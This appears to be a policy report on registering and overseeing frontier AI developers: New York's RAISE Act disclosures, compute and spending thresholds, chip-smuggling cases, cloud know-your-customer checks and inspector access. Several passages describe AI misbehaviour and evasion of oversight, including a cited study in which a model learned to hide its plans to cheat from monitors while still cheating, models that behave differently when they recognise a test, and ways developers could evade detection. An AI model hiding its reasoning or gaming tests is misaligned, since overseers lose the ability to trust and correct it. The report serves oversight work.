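The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company's disclosure statement to list every name it does business under, its main address, its New York offices and three people whom officials can contact. A private company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only name owners of at least 50%. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts.

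None of these items describes what the company is building. A company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. Under the current statute, a developer could train a model ten times larger than its last without having to update the statement, because its name, address and owners would be the same. The office can fix this without new legislation. The Act lets it decide what else the form must contain, and it may add reporting requirements, according to New York State Senate records.

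A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The Act gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete filing, which distinguishes this requirement from licensing.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on September 21, 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on November 10, and companies had 52 days to file, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit that will enforce state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop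 policy (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

Large developers will share the office's costs "pro rata", but the Act does not define the shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies registered, equal shares would be $2 million each. If the shares were proportional to revenue, a company with 60% of the five companies' combined revenue would pay $6 million.

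The penalties for not registering are small. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a publication list from the research group Epoch AI. A year of daily fines would equal less than five minutes of that spending. Wiley Rein reads the Act as also letting the attorney general seek the million-dollar penalties for a missing statement. Even so, a large developer is more likely to register to avoid public trouble with New York than to avoid the fines.

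The Act also leaves gaps for takeover risk. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured, so stealing a frontier model does not in itself create a duty to report. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

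### How a compute threshold ages

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The $139 million run of 10^26 operations described earlier would take 96 days even on 30,000 H100 chips, so few organisations could do it by accident.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The training run would then cost about $15 million and fall well below New York's threshold, though still just above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

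Threefold a year may be too slow. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of success fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another.

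| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Cost of that run at $2 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 13-fold | 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^23 | $0.8 million |

The bottom row is a stress test rather than a forecast, because Epoch AI's figure is for running models and the threshold is for training them. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which uses more computation in training but less for each answer the model later gives.

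METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's published figures on how well its base models predict the company's own code. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Larger training runs could explain some of this and better methods the rest. To the extent that better methods are responsible, a fixed threshold is becoming outdated faster than the threefold assumption implies. The figures cover only one company's models on one kind of text, so they aren't enough to set a new rate for the table, but they are a good reason not to write the old rate into law.

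Training computation also omits much of what developers now do to make a system capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computation to work through each answer. New York counts the computation used for reinforcement learning but not the computation used to produce answers. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, use ten times as much computation to run thousands of copies of it as AI researchers, and stay below the state's threshold.

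A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Many companies far behind the frontier can now afford a training run that once marked it. The $139 million run would have taken about a third of Anthropic's 2023 computing budget of $433 million. At the company's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, the same amount would cover about 31 hours.

These problems call for thresholds that move in opposite directions. An agency trying to find the company likely to build AGI first needs a threshold near the top of the industry, which rises as budgets grow. Tracking the spread of an ability already known to be dangerous requires a threshold that falls as methods improve. New York's legislature fixed one number in the statute. The office can recommend changes in its annual reports, but the first report is not due until January 2028.

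### Revenue

Revenue is easier to check than computation, since companies already report it to tax authorities and auditors. A revenue threshold also exempts universities and most start-ups. The leading American developers are far above New York's threshold of $500 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's revenue at about $14 million per employee in May 2026, and at that rate a company with 36 employees would pass the threshold.

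Sales are a poor sign of danger, though, because a company can build a powerful system before it sells anything. The test is also slow, since a company that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 1, 2028. If a registered company withdrew its products to keep its best models for its own staff, its revenue could fall below the threshold just when an inspector would most want to visit.

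Safe Superintelligence shows that a company can have the ambition and the money to build superintelligence before it has any sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." In November 2025, when the company had not yet released a product, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had raised $3 billion. At $2 a chip-hour, a third of that money would pay for seven training runs of 10^26 operations.

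Money from investors is not revenue, and an investor's own revenue counts only if it controls the company or the two have a common owner. So a laboratory funded mainly by investors could train a frontier model in New York without having to register. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the Act's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the attorney general might have to rely on general powers against persistent lawbreaking.

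### Research spending, and regulating companies instead of models

A test based on spending would catch such a laboratory. New York's original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, or more than $5 million if they were distilled from a frontier model. A summary on JD Supra describes both thresholds, and the old text on Counsel Stack confirms the one for distillation. The final Act dropped both figures, and dropping the second removed the only clause aimed at cheap copies of powerful models. The $100 million threshold would have become less effective as computing prices fell, however, because a run of 10^26 operations costs less than that once the price of a chip-hour drops below $1.44.

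A threshold based on a company's annual spending is harder to outgrow than one based on the cost of a single training run. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this kind of threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They wanted rules to apply to the company because many of the dangers come from how it behaves as a whole, including how it protects its weights and uses unreleased models. A company also changes less often than its models do, so officials would not have to decide whether each update was a new model. Nor would a small developer come under heavy rules because of one unusually large training run. As an illustration, they suggested a threshold of about $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development.

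A high spending threshold for registration would miss developers who build models cheaply through distillation. A company is also no longer the right target once it has published its model's weights, since anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. A founder could also divide a project among several firms to stay below the threshold. New York adds together the revenue of firms under common control, but that rule would not cover two separately owned laboratories that shared researchers by contract.

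Spending can also be a misleading measure of AGI work. Carmakers spend heavily on self-driving software that has little to do with AGI, while a frontier laboratory might receive free computing from an investor and record a low cost. The rule would have to count only spending on general-purpose systems and value donated computing at the market price.

For an agency concerned with takeover, Ball and Ramakrishnan have the better case for registering and supervising companies rather than individual models. The records the agency needs most, on internal use and on who controls the models, belong to the company. Officials would still have to test individual models, because two systems from one developer can differ greatly in what they can do.

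A $1 billion spending threshold for registration is too high. Anthropic was already a leading developer in 2023, when its computing bill was less than half that. A laboratory with 100 researchers costing $1 million each and one training run of 10^26 operations would spend about $239 million, so a threshold of $200 million would be more useful.

### Measured ability and declared aims

Testing a model's ability would measure what the agency cares about, and would catch an efficient or distilled model that every financial measure missed. However, the test can only happen after the model is built, and a developer could delay it or choose an easy one. A fixed threshold score would also cover more people over time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, so a law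 that used last year's best score could soon require hobbyists to register. It would be better to set the threshold relative to the best model on sale, and to apply the rule only to those who trained or substantially altered a model.

A company's declared aim is available much earlier. If a company says publicly that it is building superintelligence, the agency has less to investigate. But if the declaration alone triggered registration, companies would remove such statements from their websites, and the agency would be penalising candour. In the United States, a company might also challenge such a rule as a burden on speech. A company's statements to investors are better evidence than its public slogans, because lying to investors can be fraud and playing down an ambitious goal makes it harder to raise money.

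No single trigger is enough, so a company should have to register if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, or plans to within a year. The agency can change this number by rule.
- It spends more than $200 million a year on developing general-purpose AI, including the value of donated computing.
- It has trained or substantially altered a model that comes within a set distance of the best one on sale at hacking, deceiving people or doing AI research.
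- It has told investors, recruits or the public that it aims to build AGI or superintelligence, and it spends more than $20 million a year on the work.

This would bring in some harmless companies, which is acceptable because registration takes little work. If 60 companies filed every quarter and an official spent half a day on each filing, reading them would take 120 working days a year, less than one full-time job. Supervision takes far more work, so the agency should reserve it for the few developers whose filings give cause for concern.

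### What a filing should ask

New York's form identifies the company and its owners, and Hadfield's proposal adds the model, its data and its test results. Neither would reliably reveal whether a company is trying to build AGI, because that depends on what the company intends and how it is using the systems it already has. The following questions would be more revealing.

| Question | What the answer could reveal |
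|---|---|
| What have you told your board, investors and recruits about AGI, and what milestones have you set? | An aim missing from the website |
| How many chips do you own or rent, and how do you divide them among training, experiments, internal use and customers? | A large research effort with few customers |
| What are your largest past training run and your largest planned for the next 12 months? | A coming jump in scale |
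| What is your most capable unreleased model, and when did staff start using it? | A growing gap between internal and public systems |
| Did you train any model on another model's outputs or start from its weights? | Ability that training computation understates |
| How much of your AI research do AI systems do, and which decisions can they make alone? | Progress towards AI that improves itself |
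| Who can change a model's instructions or use it without its usual refusals? | A small group with unusual power |

The question about AI research needs the most care, because a single percentage can mislead. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, so agents account for about 76% of all workdays there. But an agent's workday may be worth much less or much more than a researcher's. The agency should also ask what share of experiments AI systems propose, run and judge, and how much computing power they can use without a person's approval.

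Suppose that at one company AI writes 95% of the code, but a researcher approves every experiment. At another, AI writes 60% of the code, but agents choose experiments overnight, run them and put the successful changes into the next model. The second company is closer to fully automated research, even though AI writes less of its code.

Companies that know this will be tempted to have someone approve everything with a click. The filing should therefore include the number of approvals and the number of people who gave them. If three people approve 600 experiments in an eight-hour day, they can spend an average of at most 2.4 minutes on each.

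Developers will object that these answers contain their most valuable secrets. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence about its research. Hadfield responds that the government already receives sensitive commercial information for tax purposes without publishing it. The agency could publish the names of registered companies, as New York will, and keep the rest confidential. It would need to protect the filings well, since a thief could use them together to choose which laboratory to target.

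A senior officer should sign each filing and face personal penalties for knowingly false answers. Companies should file every quarter and also within days of starting a much larger training run or letting AI systems approve their own experiments.

Officials can also compare a company's reported training runs with its computing capacity. A company with 50,000 chips of the kind described above can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If it reports training runs totaling 5 × 10^25 operations, they account for about 8% of that capacity. Customers and failed experiments may have used the other 92%, but the company should be able to show how much went to each.

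## Finding developers who have not registered

Officials can check a return for false statements, but if a company never files, they have to find it through traces it leaves elsewhere. They start with evidence that is cheap to collect and covers many companies at once. The table lists the main kinds of evidence in roughly the order an agency would use them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What the agency needs to get it |
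|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and resales | Chip designers, server makers, distributors, customs offices | A reporting duty for large sales, and subpoenas |
| Cloud customers | Companies that rent out computing | A duty on those companies to keep records and hand them over |
| Electricity use and building permits | Utilities, grid operators, local permit offices | Nothing for public permits, subpoenas for meter readings |
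| Satellite images | Commercial vendors | A budget |
| Hiring and publications | Mostly public | Nothing for public material, subpoenas for payrolls |
| Tips | Staff, contractors, suppliers | A confidential channel and a law against retaliation |
| Intelligence | The FBI and intelligence agencies | Sharing agreements, and usually a court order to intercept communications inside the country |

### Chip sales

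Only a few companies design the chips that large training runs need. A sales record shows who paid and where the first delivery went. If sellers had to report every sale of more than 1,000 chips, the agency could add up each buyer's holdings and write to any large buyer missing from the register.

Sales records become less useful with every resale, because the first buyer may be a broker, a leasing firm or a shell company, so the reporting duty should also cover resales. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and there is no sales record for chips they never sell. The agency would need production figures for those chips from the designer or the factory.

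Export control is the one area in which the US government already tries to track chips after a sale. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in another country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters therefore have to know who ultimately owns their customers.

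### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

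Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia had also told US officials how many chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low. That November, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in place, but two of the eight data centre operators it told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

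Fifty thousand 2023-generation chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, so the error in one seller's count of one customer's chips was large enough to hide the training of a frontier model.

A related criminal case suggests that a warehouse visit can prove little. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the real servers had already left for China when the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing replicas for a Commerce Department inspection,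 using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. These are allegations, although the defendant in the recording signed a plea agreement in September.

On December 8 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that linked the case to Megaspeed by name. They allege that the Super Micro co-founder told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. In November, 15 national security and AI policy specialists had asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself" to it (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

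An agency looking for hidden developers should therefore compare a seller's figures with customs records and the buyer's own books, because the seller profits from the sales it is counting. Its inspectors should also switch servers on and make them run a short calculation. Testing one server would expose a warehouse full of dummies. If only one server in ten is a dummy, testing 30 chosen at random has a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

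The slow pace of investigations is harder to fix. More than two years may have passed between the start of the Commerce Department's investigation and the indictment that named Megaspeed, far longer than it takes to train a frontier model.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks might have revealed the problem sooner. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported chips are where they should be. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

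In a signal-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip uses a secret key to answer, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can't fake a nearby location by adding a delay, because that makes the chip look farther away. However, someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine, and a chip that is switched off doesn't answer.

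The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but they never put it in writing.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose the method and take up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill should call for random or short-notice audits instead of "periodic" ones, since a company that expects a visit can prepare for it. The alleged dummy servers support this objection. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, signalled support for the chip measures on December 3 (Political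 Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). By December 8 the House had added the act to its annual defence bill, which Bloomberg expected Congress to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

Even so, the committee's text covers only chips that leave the United States. It would do nothing to locate an unregistered developer in Texas.

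### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

A developer that rents its chips does not appear in chip sales records, but the cloud company knows who pays the bill. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting the identity checks that banks use against money laundering. A provider would verify the identity of anyone buying very large amounts of computing, ask in general terms what it was for, and where relevant find out who was subletting it. Later it would check whether usage matched the stated purpose, and might find, for example, that a customer who claimed to be running a finished model had usage that looked like training. Providers would also warn each other about attempts to evade the checks.

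*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that cloud providers secure customers' models, keep records, verify what customers say about their work and, if necessary, cut off access.

Compute providers can do much of this detection without reading a customer's code or data. They already count chip-hours for billing and can measure the traffic between chips. Pre-training usually runs thousands of connected chips at a steady load for weeks, while serving a model to the public involves many small jobs whose number varies with the time of day.

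A customer can still hide by dividing the work among providers. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If providers had to report only customers who used more than a million chip-hours in six months, a developer could spread the run evenly over eight providers, use about 870,000 at each, and go unreported. The agency would therefore need every provider to report smaller totals too, so that it could add them up by the customer's ultimate owner.

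The largest cloud companies may also be slow to report a valued customer, because they build frontier models themselves or own shares in companies that do. But heavy penalties for failing to report can lead providers to report everything to protect themselves. American banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up.

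The United States has moved towards such checks mainly for foreign customers. Under a 2021 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to vet foreign users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this as a precedent for wider rules. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

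The threshold is 12 million points on an official scale of processing performance. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the 2023 generation, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below the frontier. The rule also adds together the performance of data centres that work as one over a network, and an agency should do the same for domestic developers. But an American company could currently train an unregistered model in an American data centre without coming under the rule.

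### Electricity and satellite images

A developer that owns its chips has to house and power them. A utility often learns of a large new connection years before the building opens, and local permit offices may learn of it at about the same time. Meter readings can show when the machines start and how steadily they run. But a bitcoin mine also draws steady power, and a developer with its own gas turbines may take little from the grid.

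Epoch AI has shown how much outsiders can find this way from public sources. It began with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By early December 2026 it covered 96 sites worldwide, with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads.

Its researchers start from news reports, permits and company announcements, then look for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate the site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and make a separate estimate from air-quality permits, which list the generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that the cooling estimates fell between 77% and 118% of reference values where these were available. The estimates can still be badly wrong.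 At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

Satellite images are cheap if an agency knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one pass over all of Texas would cost more than $10 million, so the agency should first use permits to narrow the search. It would probably not need a warrant for the images. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental inspectors to photograph an industrial plant from the air without one, though it suggested that more advanced equipment not generally available to the public might be treated differently.

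Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Epoch AI's results partly contradict them on power, but the images do not show who is using the chips or for what, and Epoch AI often cannot tell who rents a site. It estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and it misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

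A developer with 30,000 chips, for example, would fall into that gap. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, its site would draw about 42 megawatts. A grid connection has to cover peak demand, which Epoch AI's formulas put at about 52 to 61 megawatts for this site. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts, so this one would be about two to six times the usual size. It would also be one of the smallest sites on Epoch AI's list, where the largest exceeds 1,000 megawatts. An agency could not identify it as a frontier project from its size, yet it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 96 days.

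### Screening a thousand sites

A good test can still produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 large sites contain a hidden training run, and a test based on power use and satellite images catches 90% of those runs but wrongly flags 5% of the other sites (the numbers are again illustrative). The test would flag about 4.5 of the 5 real cases and 50 of the 995 others, so only about one in 12 flagged sites would contain a hidden run.

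Raiding all 54 would be unfair, and the agency would soon lose support. As a second stage, it could write to each operator asking it to name its largest users and show what share of the chips each one had. If this check were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, six or seven sites would remain, about four of them correctly flagged, and the agency would be justified in visiting them all.

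The second check has to use a different kind of evidence. If it also relied on power use, a bitcoin mine that triggered the first check would probably trigger the second. A looser first check that caught 98% of hidden runs but wrongly flagged 20% of innocent sites would send about 204 sites to the second check and catch, on average, less than half an additional hidden run.

Officials can check how well the screening works by leaving a few registered training sites in the data without telling the analysts. If the screening misses half of these sites, it is probably missing half of the unregistered ones too.

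### Hiring and publications

A sudden run of job offers to specialists in large-scale training can reveal a project before it has many chips, and so can a halt in published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

The same inference is much weaker for AI, because most leading companies now withhold research for ordinary commercial reasons. Researchers also change jobs often, and a company can advertise for AGI scientists mainly to impress investors. As AI systems take over more research, a project may need fewer people. An agency can best use hiring data to choose among sites it already suspects. A company with no AI staff that rents a flagged data centre is probably innocent, unless it is a front.

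### Tips from staff

Someone inside a project can tell the agency whether the model is a chatbot for insurance claims or an attempt at superintelligence, and who controls it. Outsiders can only guess at this from power use. To report safely, insiders need a confidential reporting channel, protection against dismissal, and freedom from contracts that forbid speaking to officials.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In Europe, the AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. A 2016 US federal law protects people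 who reveal a trade secret to officials in confidence, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Staff have already revealed facts about AI companies that satellite images could not show. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. One former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. He later told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. In July 2024 the same newspaper reported, citing insiders, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal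 messaging system in 2023 and that the company had not told the police.

In each of these cases, as with the unreleased models that Mills's sources described in 2026, the public learned the facts from journalists. One reason is that much of what worries AI researchers is legal, so protections for people who report illegal conduct do not cover it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A registration law partly solves this, because staff can then report an unregistered frontier project as a violation.

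Whistleblowing has other limits. SB 53's protection from retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes engineers who maintain the cluster, contractors, and everyone at a company that has stayed below the law's computing threshold. Foreign staff who report their employer may lose their visas along with their jobs. A small team can also restrict information so tightly that any leak must have come from one of five people. And if AI agents do most of the work, few humans will know enough to report anything, which is especially dangerous if a handful of insiders are planning to seize power.

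A reward can offset some of the risk an informant takes. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and in fiscal year 2023 it received more than 18,000 tips and made awards to 68 people. Under the same formula, someone who reported an unregistered developer in New York would get nothing, because a full year of the state's fines for failing to register comes to only $365,000. A fixed reward of perhaps $1 million for exposing an unregistered frontier project would mean more to an engineer with valuable shares to lose. It would also attract false tips from rivals and resentful former staff, so officials would have to check each claim against chip, cloud or power records before acting on it.

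Whistleblower protection should cover anyone who reports an unregistered project in good faith, including employees of cloud companies, server makers and utilities. These employees have less to lose than the developer's own staff, and one of them may be the first to notice the project.

### Intelligence

Intelligence agencies are most useful for finding state-run projects abroad, but they may also learn that a domestic company is a front or that a foreign government is paying for its chips. The FBI and the Commerce Department already worked together on the server case, and Jay Clayton, who announced the March charges as a federal prosecutor, now leads both the intelligence community and the Super Intelligence Force.

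Secret evidence about equipment with more than one use is easy to misread. Before the Iraq war, the CIA judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. A large chip purchase is at least as ambiguous. The agency's own engineers should see the raw evidence and be able to record a dissent. No company should face penalties based on intelligence that officials cannot support with evidence they can show a judge.

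### Why the physical evidence is getting weaker

Most of these methods work best on one large cluster training one model from scratch. If a developer spread the 30,000 chips in the earlier example over ten sites, each would draw 4.2 megawatts and look like an ordinary small data centre. Training across distant sites is slower and harder because the chips have to exchange results, but newer methods let them do so less often. The network links between the sites would still be visible, as would the common owner or whoever pays for them.

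As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips and less power to train an equally capable model. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a developer two years from now could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 3,300 chips running for the same 96 days. The chips would draw less than 5 megawatts, and the site would be too small to attract attention from anyone screening satellite images for large sites.

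A developer who starts from someone else's model may not need a cluster. If the weights are public, the download is the visible part of the work. If the developer trains on the answers of a commercial model, the best evidence is in the records of the company that runs that model. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The agency should require registered developers to report large-scale copying of this kind, because their logs may contain evidence of a project that would not appear in chip and power records.

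To find small projects, the agency will depend increasingly on information from people and from other AI companies. It should still collect chip and power data, because running millions of copies of a model takes a lot of hardware even if training it did not.

### The privacy objection

A government that records who rents computers and why could learn about a company's plans, a newspaper's investigation or a political group's campaign tools before they became public. Officials might start with frontier AI and later use the same records for tax, immigration or copyright cases. Thieves would want the database as well. Customers who disliked the rules could move to foreign providers, which would reduce what the agency could see.

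Supporters reply that the rules would reach very few customers. Using a million chip-hours in six months costs about $2 million, which rules out nearly every private person. Providers already hold customers' names and billing totals, and the agency would not need to see anyone's code, prompts or data at the screening stage. The law could require officials to delete records of customers they had cleared and forbid other departments to use those records. Cloud companies could also argue for the right to contest the agency's demands before a neutral decision-maker. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have that chance when police demand their guest registers.

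These replies are convincing for now, but they depend on the high threshold, which will be harder to maintain as algorithms improve. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million today. In two years, training an equally capable model might cost $1.5 million if algorithms improve threefold each year, or about $80,000 at Epoch AI's thirteenfold rate. An agency that lowered its threshold to keep up would soon be collecting records on university laboratories and ordinary start-ups.

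Congress should bar the agency by statute from collecting records in bulk on customers who buy less than a set amount of computing, perhaps $1 million in six months. To see a smaller customer's records, officials would need a specific reason, such as a credible tip, and a judge's approval. Some small, dangerous projects would escape the routine checks, but catching them all would require watching nearly everyone who rents a powerful computer. That would give officials a kind of power that the agency is supposed to prevent.

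## Giving inspectors legal powers and access

Once a tip or chip records lead officials to a company, the officials can see only what the law lets them demand. The table lists the kinds of access they might need, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Access | What inspectors could learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company has tested, promised and told its board | The company writes them with inspectors in mind |
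| Interviews under a duty to answer truthfully | Whether staff do what the documents describe | Reprisals against staff who speak frankly |
| Logs of internal use | Who uses the strongest models, for what, and with which permissions | Exposure of employees' and customers' private work |
| The model, through an interface | What it does in ordinary use | It may recognise a test and behave differently |
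| Versions without safeguards | What a thief or an insider could make it do | Testers could obtain dangerous instructions |
| Records of the model's reasoning | Whether it noticed the test or planned to deceive | Rivals could use leaked records to train a copy |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded, and whether the model had seen the test questions | Loss of the company's best research secrets |
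| Weights | Whether the model is hiding an ability | Theft of the whole model |
| Entry to premises | Whether there are systems the company never mentioned | Disruption, and a fight in court |

To detect a takeover by people, inspectors may need only the first three rows. Suppose a company says that 40 employees can use its strongest model without the usual refusals, but the logs show 46 accounts, and one of the extra six is running a third of the company's AI agents. Inspectors would have an urgent question for the chief executive without needing access to the weights. The later rows matter more for detecting a model with aims of its own.

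Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors may find open plans to cheat in these records. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down such plans. It learned to leave the plans out and went on cheating. An agency that fined companies for alarming passages would encourage them to train their models in the same way. Inspectors should instead ask whether the developer has ever rewarded or punished the model for its written reasoning. If it has, the absence of such plans is only weak evidence that the model doesn't cheat.

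### What examiners can conclude from limited access

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the main argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an examiner can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, so the examiner can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's parts and retrain it. Casper and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documents and internal test results behind the model.

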